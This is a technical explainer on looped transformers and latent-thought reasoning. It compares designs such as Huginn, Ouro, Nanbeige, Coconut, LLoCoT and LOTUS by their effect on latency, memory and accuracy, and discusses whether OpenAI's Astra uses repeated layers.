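Astra's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% as facts are added, even though each fact is well known. Subramani estimates that Astra can chain about four or five facts without writing out the steps, and Sol two or three. The test was informal and had only 24 questions, but it shows why the time horizon can mislead. Someone who knew the facts could answer even the longest version in under two minutes, well within Astra's estimated horizon, yet Astra usually gets it wrong. How long a person takes depends on how much work a problem requires, whether or not the steps depend on one another.

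An experiment with filler text separates parallel computation from serial depth. The researchers who tested Astra added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. These contain no information about the problem, but they give the model at least 500 extra positions at which to compute. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The model reads the numbers during prefill, so they should add very little to the wait. They also don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, so on these problems Astra must have been short of parallel computation as well as depth. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on science questions, but adding ten filler numbers lowered it by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning.

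Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's improvement over GPT-4 at answering without written steps therefore seems to come mostly from using each layer better. But Astra reportedly also repeats some of its layers, and Subramani suspects that this repetition helps more than the modest increase in depth implies.

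Subramani's estimates also give a rough idea of how much this could shorten long reasoning. If a problem needs 1,000 dependent steps and a pass can handle two or three, the model needs about 400 passes, which would take 4 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. At four or five steps per pass, it needs about 220 passes, which would take 2.2 seconds.

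## Does running the same layers repeatedly save time?

A looped model runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. This lets it perform more sequential steps in each forward pass without extra weights, so it might need to write out fewer steps. But every extra run takes time, so looping shortens the wait only if the model writes much less, and the main studies of looped models have not shown that it does. Some newer designs overlap the runs and avoid most of the delay, but their developers have used them to improve accuracy, not to shorten the models' written reasoning.

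### How a looped model works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, is a simple example. It has 22 layers, and Raschka explains what happens to each token:

1. The token's vector passes through layers 1 to 22, as in an ordinary model.
2. The hidden state from layer 22 goes back into layer 1 and passes through all 22 layers again, with the same weights.
3. The model uses the result of the second run to compute the probabilities for the next token.

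*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model that stores 22 layers of weights and runs them twice, so each token takes 44 layer-steps, as many as in an ordinary 44-layer model. Its developers, a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, report that it beats two much larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, on a range of agent benchmarks. They also improved the training data, so looping may explain only part of this result.

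*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The larger version has 48 layers, so each token goes through 192 layer computations in sequence.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats only its middle layers. Each token passes through two opening layers, then several times through a block of four, then through two closing layers. The block also receives the output of the opening layers on every run, so it keeps access to the original input. The number of runs varied randomly during training, with a mean of 32, and users can choose the number, up to at least 64. At 32 runs, each token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layer computations, although the model stores only eight layers.

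Looped models can still write out their reasoning. The repeated layers just do more work before each token.

### How much less the model has to write

Suppose a model has *D* layers and runs a fraction *f* of them *R* times. The other layers run once, so the number of layer-steps per token is

*D*(1 − *f*) + *DfR* = *D* × (1 + *f*(*R* − 1)).

If every layer-step takes the same time, each token takes 1 + *f*(*R* − 1) times as long as it would with a single run. The model finishes sooner only if

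**new tokens ÷ old tokens < 1 ÷ (1 + *f*(*R* − 1)).**

Running half the layers twice makes each token take 1.5 times as long, so the model has to write over a third fewer tokens.

Measurements fit this formula well. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that when a whole model was run twice, each token took 1.96 to 1.99 times as long. The formula gives 2. *Looped Transformers*, a review of the field by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), lists Huginn's speed on one GPU as 726 tokens per second with 8 runs and 201 with 32. This is a 3.6-fold slowdown, close to the formula's 16.5 ÷ 4.5 = 3.7.

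An agent has to shorten its reasoning more, because looping also slows down its tool calls and answers. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that reasoning makes up 86% of the tokens and that the number of other tokens stays the same.

| Layers repeated | Runs | Time per token | Cut needed in all tokens | Cut needed if only reasoning shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 1.5× | 33% | 39% |
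| All (Nanbeige) | 2 | 2× | 50% | 58% |
| All (Ouro) | 4 | 4× | 75% | 87% |
| Half (Huginn) | 32 | 16.5× | 94% | Impossible |

With Huginn's 32 runs, the tool calls and answers alone would take 2.3 times as long as the agent's entire output took before. Once each token takes more than about seven times as long (1 ÷ 0.14), the agent would be slower overall even if it wrote no reasoning at all.

Prefill slows down too, since the input has to go through the repeated layers as many times as the output does.

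These figures compare a looped model with the same layers run once, which would be a weaker model. A looped model usually takes about as long per token as an ordinary model with the same number of layer-steps. It can be faster if each layer repeats immediately, while its weights are still in the processor. Le and colleagues cite MobileLLM, a phone model with 125 million parameters and 30 layers. On an iPhone 13, it took 15.6 ms to run each layer once and 16.0 ms to run each layer twice in a row, while a model with 60 different layers took 29.0 ms. The second run added little time, presumably because the phone had just fetched the weights.

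This benefit would be harder to get with a large model. In the earlier example of 100 GB of weights in 100 layers on eight chips, each chip holds 125 MB of every layer, which is probably too much to keep beside the arithmetic units. Nanbeige and Ouro also go through all their other layers before they return to the first. Immediate repetition also doesn't shorten the exchanges between chips, which took 6 ms per token in that example. Running half the layers twice would add another 3 ms.

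A model could also save time by repeating the layers only as many times as each token requires, which makes *R* in the formula an average. Huginn can stop when another run barely changes its predicted probabilities. But stopping early doesn't always save time. Ouro's released software can choose the output of an earlier run, but it still carries out all four runs. On a shared server, tokens that stop early leave gaps in the batch. A scheduler by Le and colleagues fills these gaps, and it raised throughput by 30–53% on Ouro and Huginn. The test replayed stopping decisions recorded in advance, so it left out the time needed to make them.

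### What looping does to memory

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not for the key-value cache. Layer 1 receives a different hidden state on the second run than on the first, so it produces different keys and values, and later tokens need both sets. Nanbeige therefore stores the weights of a 22-layer model and the cache of a 44-layer one. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that sequential loops multiply both the time per token and the cache, which can make a model with many loops impractical on a small device.

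Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that running the layers a second time effectively doubled the peak memory that attention needed on Apple computers. Splitting the input into chunks during prefill allowed texts 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 GB. Nanbeige's developers tried letting both runs share a cache, which halved the cache's size, but the model gained less from looping, so they kept the caches separate.

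The larger cache also slows decoding. If a model ran its layers twice per token and wrote half as many tokens, its reasoning cache would be the same size as before.

Storing fewer weights could matter more for chips that keep all the weights on the chip itself, such as those from Cerebras. A model with half as many stored weights needs fewer of these chips, so it spends less time passing results between them. None of the looped-model studies discussed here tests this.

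### Can loops take the place of written steps?

In theory, running the same layers repeatedly can save time. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that a looped model can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, and that running its layers *L* times per token lets it write 1/*L* as many tokens as the same construction without loops. The model writes down only every *L*th step of the computation and keeps the steps in between in its hidden states.

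But each token then takes *L* times as long. The total number of runs is unchanged, so the model finishes no sooner.

Zhou and Lu say that what their proof might mean for real language models is conjecture, and they have no experiments to support it. They also suspect that such a solution would be hard to learn when *L* is large, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps. An earlier proof by Saunshi and colleagues also replaces each written step with one loop. Le and colleagues point out that this construction also needs extra token positions and wider hidden states, so extra depth alone isn't enough.

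Repeating only part of the model improves the result. If each run replaces one written token, the number of tokens falls by a factor of *R*, and

**new time ÷ old time = (1 + *f*(*R* − 1)) ÷ *R* = *f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *R*.**

If half the layers are in the loop, running them twice cuts the wait by a quarter, and more runs can't cut it by more than half. If only a tenth of the layers are in the loop, the wait could fall by almost 90%. The gain would be larger if a single run could replace a whole written step such as "17 × 20 = 340", which takes several tokens. The time saved therefore depends largely on how small a block of layers can replace a written step.

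*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tests the most favourable case, a single layer run repeatedly, with under a million parameters. In one task, the model must determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Each run carries information across only one link. With at least one run per link, the model was always right about paths of up to eight links, although training had covered only up to five. With one run too few, it did no better than guessing. It also failed at ten links, no matter how many runs it made.

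Chen's model did worse on relationships it had to piece together from shuffled sentences. On chains of five links, accuracy rose from about 70% with one run to 82% with twelve, and on chains of nine it was close to chance. The time grew in proportion to the number of runs, as the theory predicts. Chen argues that a 24-layer model writing one token per step would need 24 times as many successive layer-steps. But Chen trained a separate model for each task and compared it with models that answer directly, not with one that writes out its steps.

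Results from language models are less encouraging. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K's school word problems and found that running its layers extra times without written reasoning did not make it as accurate as writing out its steps did. Huginn is a small research model, so a larger one with more training might do better.

Loops seem to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model that ran the same layers four or five times matched an ordinary model about twice its size on two reasoning benchmarks. The looped model did worse across all the benchmarks combined and used more computation to answer.

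Whether a looped model saves time depends on how much it writes, which few studies measure. Le and colleagues mention a model that loops over a hidden workspace before answering. It took 11.5 seconds on coding prompts, compared with 15.2 seconds for written reasoning, but the two may have differed in the length and quality of their output. Raschka describes a related design that passes each token's final hidden state to the next token. With this design, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

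### Overlapping the loops

Like speculative decoding, looping could make use of idle arithmetic units, by applying each weight to several runs at once, if the second run did not have to wait for the first. Wu and colleagues remove this wait by passing the result to the next token:

**input to run ℓ on token *n* = embedding of token *n* + output of run ℓ − 1 on token *n* − 1.**

The previous token's results are already available when the model starts on the current one, so it can do all the runs for the current token together in one forward pass, which reads the weights once. The researchers tested the method on a ByteDance model that uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters for each token.

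| Design | Time per token | Cache | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.8 ms | 280 MB | 34.7 |
| Two runs in sequence | 9.4 ms | 560 MB | 39.7 |
| Two overlapped runs, separate caches | 5.9 ms | 560 MB | 39.6 |
| Two overlapped runs, shared cache | 4.8 ms | 280 MB | 36.2 |
| The same, plus a small cache of recent tokens | 4.9 ms | 284 MB | 39.7 |
| Three overlapped runs, with the same caches | 5.0 ms | 287 MB | 40.8 |

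The small extra cache covers only the last 64 tokens but restores nearly all the accuracy lost through sharing. Even with 64 requests in a batch, each token took 4% longer than in the ordinary model, so the model needs to write only about 4% fewer tokens to finish sooner.

Overlapping can also save time without shortening the reasoning. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary model with an overlapped one that had a third fewer layers and ran them twice. The overlapped model scored 62.6 on average, compared with 62.1 for the ordinary model, and took about 30% less time per token. This is the clearest example of looping saving time, though it comes from ByteDance's own unreleased models.

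With overlapped loops, the newest token enters every run at the same moment, so it passes through the layers only once before the model has to choose the next token. Earlier text benefits from the extra runs, but a calculation that depends on the newest token gets no extra depth. Overlapped loops may therefore be worse than sequential ones at replacing a chain of written reasoning steps.

The accuracy gains are also less secure than they look in the table. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models of up to a billion parameters at Meta and found that the original method often performed little better than an ordinary model, or worse. One cause was that the two vectors in the sum differed greatly in size, so the larger could outweigh the smaller. Rescaling each vector separately and controlling how they were mixed solved most of the problem. With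 these changes, two overlapped runs did better than ordinary looping at every training budget shown for the largest models. With four runs, the overlapped version fell further behind a sequential version that had the same changes. *InfuseLoop* (2026), which proposes another overlapped design, also notes that running loops efficiently doesn't guarantee that more of them will help.

### How many loops are worth having

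Most of the recent large experiments run the layers twice. Nanbeige's developers found that more runs improved the model only slightly, slowed training and made it less stable. Ekbote and colleagues tried up to 32 runs on their smallest models. The gains shrank as they added runs, and eventually some models got worse or became unstable in training. They stopped at four or eight runs on their larger models because of the cost.

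Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Loop the Loopies!* that a developer with *N* times the training budget normally gets a better model by using *N* times the parameters than by running the same layers *N* times. Their own model, Loopie, runs its layers twice and uses 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. They report that looping was the better choice for Loopie, including when compared with an ordinary model that had the same training cost and uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

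*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organisations, gives a more precise estimate of the gain. The researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice while keeping computation per token, total parameters and cache size nearly constant. For example, a 12-layer model that repeats six layers does 18 layers of processing per token. To offset the extra six, they reduced the width of the hidden states from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They made up for the lost parameters by raising the number of expert blocks in each layer from 192 to 288. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters (excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors), the looped version needed 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Running the layers twice worked better than running them three or four times.

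That saving is in training, and it doesn't make the finished model faster. The looped version is designed to use about as much computation per token as the ordinary version, but it runs 50% more layer-steps, and each one adds software overhead and communication between chips.

Another scaling study, by Schwethelm and colleagues, shows why many runs are hard to justify. It estimates that running a block *r* times is worth about as much as having *r*^0.46 different blocks. By that estimate, two runs are worth about 1.4 blocks and four are worth about 1.9, but four runs take twice as long as two.

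Huginn is the main example of a language model with many loops, and its returns also diminish. According to Le and colleagues, it scores 58.5% with 8 runs, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Going from 16 to 32 runs nearly halves the speed and adds only half a percentage point. Raschka says mathematics and programming benefit more from extra runs than HellaSwag does. Training methods may also improve. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a training method for more than two runs, tested on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

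Kahn (2026) reports much larger savings in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, citing unnamed studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. One explanation Kahn gives is that tokens don't have to pass through every layer, but in Nanbeige and Ouro they pass through every layer repeatedly.

The range fits savings in model size better than savings in computation. Ouro's version with 2.6 billion parameters reportedly matches models with up to 12 billion, so it stores 78% fewer weights than the largest of them. But it uses those weights four times per token, which takes about as much computation as a model with 10.4 billion parameters, only 13% less than one with 12 billion. Huginn stores 3.5 billion parameters and can use as much computation as a model with 50 billion. Designs that repeat the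 layers for only some tokens do save computation. Le and colleagues cite one, Mixture-of-Recursions, that used about 25% less computation per token than an ordinary model and was slightly more accurate.

### GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Raschka thinks this is very likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Kahn comes closer to confirming it, reporting that OpenAI researchers called the story alarmist and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

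OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to this report by saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how many times Astra can run the same layers, but the limit depends on how many layers it stores and repeats. If Astra stores half as many layers as GPT-4 and repeats them all, it can run them up to four times. If it stores as many as GPT-4 and repeats half of them, it can run that half up to three times. If it stores twice as many, it doesn't repeat any. One outside estimate is three or four runs, assuming Astra stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published either model's layer count.

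In one outside test, Astra did better than twice the depth would suggest. A model gets the starting values of four variables and a list of instructions such as "b = b − d", and must give the final value of one variable without writing out any working. Astra got half the answers right on lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. It later turned out that Astra could sometimes predict the result using statistical shortcuts, without following every step. On new versions meant to block these shortcuts, Astra still handled lists roughly three times as long as any other model tested could.

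Astra's other results without written steps probably come from better use of each layer, which could account for much of this too. Some outsiders suspect a shared cache instead. Huginn can save memory by reusing cache slots. With ten runs and five slots, for example, run 6 overwrites what run 1 saved. Run 1 on the next token can then use a result from run 6 on the previous token, so a chain of hidden computation could continue from token to token, beyond the depth of any single pass. But run 1 would have to wait for that result, so the model could no longer process its input in parallel, and prefill would become about as slow as decoding. Because the whole arithmetic problem is in the input, a shared cache is an unlikely explanation for Astra's results.

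Astra's speed doesn't suggest that OpenAI designed it to write quickly. It writes 39 tokens per second, while OpenAI's claims for Ultrafast imply a standard speed of roughly 54 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those speeds, Astra has to write over a quarter fewer tokens than Sol to finish first. It does use fewer at the same accuracy, but Raschka credits Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data. The lower speed could come from looping, a larger model or the number of users on each chip.

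### Why developers use loops

Developers of looped models mostly want better results from a fixed number of parameters or a fixed training budget. Nanbeige's developers wanted a small model to reason better, and the SMELT and Loopie teams wanted better models for the same training budget. Geiping and colleagues wanted a model that could think for longer without special training data or long texts, and reason in ways that are hard to put into words. Kahn says the attraction for OpenAI's customers is lower cost, and adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

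The studies that discuss waiting time usually treat it as a disadvantage of looping. Wu and colleagues write that sequential looping has no inherent advantage when models have the same time per token, and they designed the overlapped version to fix this. Chen argues that looping can take less time than written reasoning, but puts more emphasis on the memory it saves.

If OpenAI does loop Astra's layers, none of these accounts says it does so to shorten waits. Getting a better model from the same training budget would be a sufficient reason. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture.

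## Does replacing written steps with hidden states save time?

A looped model still writes out its reasoning, but a model can also replace written steps with latent thoughts, which are hidden states that it feeds back to itself as input. A latent thought usually takes a full forward pass, like a token, so it saves time only if it replaces several tokens or if the model computes many latent thoughts in the same pass. In tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, computing them together made the reasoning phase between 2.5 and about 40 times as fast, at about the same accuracy as written reasoning. But the test problems needed little reasoning, and some kinds of latent thought are much harder to train.

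### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). Coconut skips the choice of a token between one pass and the next:

1. The model reads the question and then a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. The last layer's hidden state goes straight back into the first layer as the next input. This is one latent thought.
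3. The model repeats step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

Because the model doesn't have to settle on a token, a latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once. Hao and colleagues saw this in logic puzzles about invented categories, where the model has to find a chain of statements, such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", that leads to the right category. In one puzzle, the most likely first step had a probability of only 33% after one latent thought. After the second, the model gave 87% to a category that followed from a different first step. The researchers compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores several paths side by side.

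GPT-2, a small model, was trained to reason both in written steps and in hidden states, and was timed on an A100 answering one question at a time. The number of passes includes those used to produce the answer.

| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% in 25.0 passes, 0.26 s | 34.1% in 8.2 passes, 0.09 s |
| Logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | 98.8% in 92.5 passes, 0.85 s | 99.8% in 9.0 passes, 0.11 s |
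| Logic puzzles that need planning (ProsQA) | 77.5% in 49.4 passes, 0.47 s | 97.0% in 14.2 passes, 0.15 s |

Dividing the times by the passes gives 9 to 12 milliseconds per pass in every case, so a latent thought was no faster than a token. Coconut saved time because it used fewer passes. If *n* latent thoughts replace *m* tokens of reasoning, then

**new reasoning time ÷ old reasoning time = *n* ÷ *m*.**

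On GSM8K, Coconut replaced about 23 tokens with six latent thoughts, which cut the reasoning time by roughly three quarters but lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The best speculative decoding methods save a similar amount of time without changing the model's output. Speculative decoding would also be hard to combine with Coconut, because a drafter can't propose a token where the model doesn't write one.

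The logic puzzles needed hardly any latent thoughts, although the results look like a clear win for them. Stepwise internalisation, which puts nothing in place of the written steps, scored 99.8% on the first set and 98.2% on the second, with fewer passes than Coconut. Latent thoughts helped only on GSM8K, where they raised accuracy from 30.0% with internalisation to 34.1%.

### Many latent thoughts in one pass

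Coconut computes its latent thoughts one at a time because each depends on the one before it. Two designs from 2026 remove most of this delay. They give the model a block of blank positions, update them all in one pass, and repeat the pass a few times with the updated hidden states, as in a looped model. Reasoning time then depends mainly on the number of passes, and much less on the number of latent thoughts.

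In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues tested one of these designs, LLoCoT, at Qualcomm. LLoCoT updates 64 latent thoughts together in two rounds. They compared it with written reasoning and with NF-CoT, which produces 64 latent thoughts one after another. All three methods used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on short programming tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

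| | Written reasoning | Latent thoughts in sequence | Latent thoughts in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for reasoning | 81.5 | 64 | 2 |
| Time for reasoning | 2.47 s | 1.98 s | 0.06 s |
| Time to first token of answer | 3.17 s | 2.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Time for whole response | 15.16 s | 13.73 s | 11.47 s |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Peak memory | 3.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB |
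| Average accuracy | 63.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

A pass took about 30 ms in all three columns, whether it handled one token or 64 latent thoughts. Replacing text with latent thoughts computed one at a time therefore saved only a fifth of the reasoning time, while computing them together saved nearly all of it.

The whole response was only 1.3 times as fast, because the model still had to write a program of about 400 tokens. An agent that reasons at length before a short tool call would gain more.

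Thirty milliseconds per token is also very slow for such a small model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 2.15 ms per token for a similar model on a newer chip. At that speed, 81.5 tokens of reasoning would take less than 0.2 seconds. LLoCoT might still be about 40 times as fast, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. A version of the model trained to answer without any reasoning scored 62.7%, only half a point below the version that wrote out its reasoning. These tasks therefore can't show whether latent thoughts can replace reasoning that a model needs.

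GSM8K is a better test, because written reasoning makes a large difference there. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) used it in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* to test LOTUS, a similar design, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. LOTUS has six blocks of 25 latent thoughts, one block for each step of a typical solution, and updates all 150 together in six rounds. It scored 70.0%, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 38.3% for answering directly. Thinking took 133 ms, compared with 339 ms for written reasoning, and the whole response took 181 ms instead of 384 ms.

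The gain was larger when the written version used full sentences instead of bare equations. Written reasoning then took 964 ms and LOTUS took 141 ms, making LOTUS 6.9 times as fast. Accuracy was almost the same (68.4% written and 68.1% latent). If the same speedup applied to the reasoning of the web-browsing agent that spent 54.6% of its time reasoning, the whole run would be 1 ÷ (0.454 + 0.546/6.9) ≈ 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

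### Width is cheap and depth is not

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of latent thoughts in the finished model while keeping six rounds.

| Latent thoughts | Thinking time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 111 ms | 51.4% |
| 30 | 120 ms | 59.4% |
| 150 | 133 ms | 70.0% |
| 300 | 141 ms | 70.5% |

Using fifty times as many latent thoughts took only 27% longer. Cutting the number of rounds, however, lowered scores sharply. With 150 latent thoughts, models trained for four rounds scored 52.6%, while models trained for two scored 14.6%, which is worse than answering directly. Six rounds were probably necessary because each step of a solution tends to depend on the one before.

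Extra latent thoughts take little time because, like speculative decoding, they use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Pope estimates that a chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, so a pass can process about 300 positions before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Two users with 150 latent thoughts each would reach that limit.

On a busy server, the extra arithmetic would therefore take extra time. LOTUS processes 150 positions six times, or 900 in all, to replace working that is typically about 24 tokens long when written as equations, so it does dozens of times as much arithmetic. Neither study tested more than one request at a time, so their speed-ups apply to a user with a chip to themselves. An operator with full servers might find latent thoughts slower and more expensive than text.

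### Which problems have a parallel shortcut

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, worked out which problems latent reasoning can speed up in principle. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They treat a problem as a network of small operations, some of which need the results of others. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. They prove that

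- written reasoning can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to its **size**
- latent reasoning can solve it in a number of rounds proportional to its **depth**.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes about 1,023 written steps, but only ten rounds of latent reasoning if the model adds pairs of numbers in parallel. At 10 ms per step or round, the written steps take about 10 seconds and the latent rounds take a tenth of a second. If each operation depends on the previous one, however, none can run in parallel, and latent reasoning needs as many rounds as there are written steps.

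The proof allows the model to grow with the problem, so that its hidden states have room for all the intermediate results at each level. A model of fixed size would run out of room on large problems. The saving is also relative to a single stream of text, and a model that wrote several branches in parallel could achieve part of it.

A second theorem shows that latent reasoning can solve more problems than written reasoning in the same number of steps, even when the writing is efficient. This result depends on the standard assumption in complexity theory that deeper circuits are more powerful. For an input of length *n*, latent reasoning with about (log *n*)^*k* rounds can solve everything that a circuit of that depth can, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a power of *n*. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only what a circuit of depth (log *n*)^(*k*−1)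 can, because every log *n* written steps fit into a circuit of constant depth.

Xu and Sato tested the prediction by training small models on problems with known parallel solutions.

| Task | Looped latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 operations | 100% in 6 rounds | 100% in 32 steps |
| Finding whether a path connects two points | 99% in 6 rounds | 100% in 64 steps |
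| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99% in 4 rounds | 83% in 64 steps |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 91% in 8 rounds | 95% in 64 steps |

They argue that a round takes about as long as a written step because the round makes better use of the chip. Grau García and colleagues report equal pass times for 64 positions, which supports this. But the looped models in Xu and Sato's analysis reprocess the entire text in every round, and an agent's text can run to tens of thousands of tokens. LLoCoT and LOTUS avoid this reprocessing by storing the question in a cache and updating only the latent thoughts.

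Written reasoning has an advantage of its own because the model chooses tokens with some randomness. Random trials can quickly give approximate answers to some problems, such as estimating how many combinations satisfy a long list of conditions. A model can write out random combinations, check each one and count the successes. Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning without randomness can't match this on some problems, again under a standard assumption. The limit may not apply to LLoCoT, which samples its latent thoughts from a distribution.

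Xu and Sato conclude that latent reasoning suits problems with efficient parallel solutions, and that written reasoning suits more complex ones. Long reasoning by frontier models probably involves both kinds of problem, but their comparison doesn't show in what proportion.

### Hidden states alongside the text

Some designs keep all the written tokens but also pass a hidden state from each token to the next. These models still need one forward pass per token, so they save time only if they then write fewer tokens.

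The Latent Recurrent Transformer, developed at Microsoft (Huang, He et al., *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, 2026), feeds the hidden state from a layer just above the middle of the stack into the layers of the next token. Early layers can then use conclusions reached late in the previous pass. In models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, this improved text prediction but made each token take 9% longer. With extra training, the smaller model predicted text as well as a looped model that ran all its layers three times per token, so it offers much of the benefit of looping with much less delay. It would have to write 8% fewer tokens than an ordinary model to finish sooner, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether it writes fewer.

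The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back the last layer's hidden state instead. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out how little information a token carries. A choice from their vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens passes on at most 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it consists of 1,536 numbers. Their model combines the two:

**next input = (transformed hidden state) × (gate computed from the token),**

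where the gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. The model had a billion parameters, and decoding was 2.3% slower than without the feedback. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, a version that had read 400 billion tokens scored 70.7% on GSM8K, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

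According to Raschka, this design wrote shorter reasoning until instruction tuning removed the effect. In their paper, Wang and colleagues say only that the effect was less pronounced after instruction tuning or when the prompt included worked examples. They suspect the model was copying the style of the examples, which came from ordinary models that write everything out. Training the model on its own reasoning might keep it brief, but they haven't tried this.

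The reported token savings are small. On competition mathematics, the base model averaged 607 tokens with feedback and 620 without, a 2% reduction that is just about enough to offset the slower decoding. On one of the two programming benchmarks, it wrote 5% more tokens with feedback.

The feedback also rules out multi-token prediction, at least in its current form, because the model can't process a token before it has the hidden state from the previous one. A full-bandwidth model would have to generate about a third fewer tokens to make up for losing a 1.5-fold speed-up like Gemma 4's.

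### The cost of sequential training

Ordinary models train quickly because the training text already exists. A model can process 8,000 tokens in one parallel pass and learn to predict each one from the real tokens before it. If the input at each position includes the previous position's hidden state, the model has to process the tokens in order, and exact training on the same text would take 8,000 successive passes.

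Coconut has this problem on a small scale. A training example with *n* latent thoughts needs *n* + 1 successive passes, so six latent thoughts need seven passes and a thousand would need 1,001. LOTUS and LLoCoT largely avoid the problem because their number of successive passes depends on the number of rounds, not the number of latent thoughts.

Wang and colleagues approximate the exact method with a few parallel passes over the whole text:

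1. The first pass is an ordinary one.
2. In the second, each position also receives the hidden state that its left-hand neighbour had in the first.
3. In the third, each receives its neighbour's hidden state from the second, and so on.

After *k* passes, the feedback has carried information from one position *k* − 1 positions to the right. Three passes were usually enough for the hidden states to settle. A training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. To limit the extra computation, the researchers used ordinary single passes for the first three quarters of training, which kept the total to between 1.28 and 1.5 times the usual amount.

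The method is somewhat fragile. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback ran longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of training fixed this for a model trained on 200 billion tokens, but the same schedule failed at 400 billion, and the researchers had to add more passes. They don't know why three passes are usually enough.

Huang and colleagues use a different approximation. After an ordinary first pass, their method updates the odd-numbered positions and then the even-numbered ones, which roughly doubles the computation. With equal training compute, their model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary one, even though it had seen only half as much text.

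Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the training software often recalculates the probability of each token after the model writes an attempt. An ordinary model can do this in one parallel pass over the finished text, but a model with feedback also needs the hidden states, which the text doesn't contain. Huang and colleagues stored these states during the attempt and used them as a starting point for the recalculation. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 12% to 14%, compared with 7% for an ordinary model.

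The same gap affects deployed agents. When a busy server has deleted an agent's cache, it can rebuild an ordinary model's cache from the text in one parallel pass. A full-bandwidth model needs three or four passes, and the rebuilt cache is still approximate. In a small test, a cache rebuilt with three passes led to the same next token at 99.88% of positions.

### Learning from written steps

Nobody knows what a good latent thought looks like, so developers can't show a model examples as they can with written steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives this as the reason Coconut needs a staged training schedule. The schedule is like that of stepwise internalisation, but it replaces the removed steps with latent thoughts. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages, accuracy on GSM8K was 14.4%, no better than the 16.5% of a model trained without any written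 steps.

The parallel designs also learn from written solutions, though more directly. LOTUS trains each latent thought to predict a particular token of the written solution. Without these targets, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. For LLoCoT, a separate model compresses each written solution into 64 vectors, and LLoCoT learns to produce similar vectors from the question alone.

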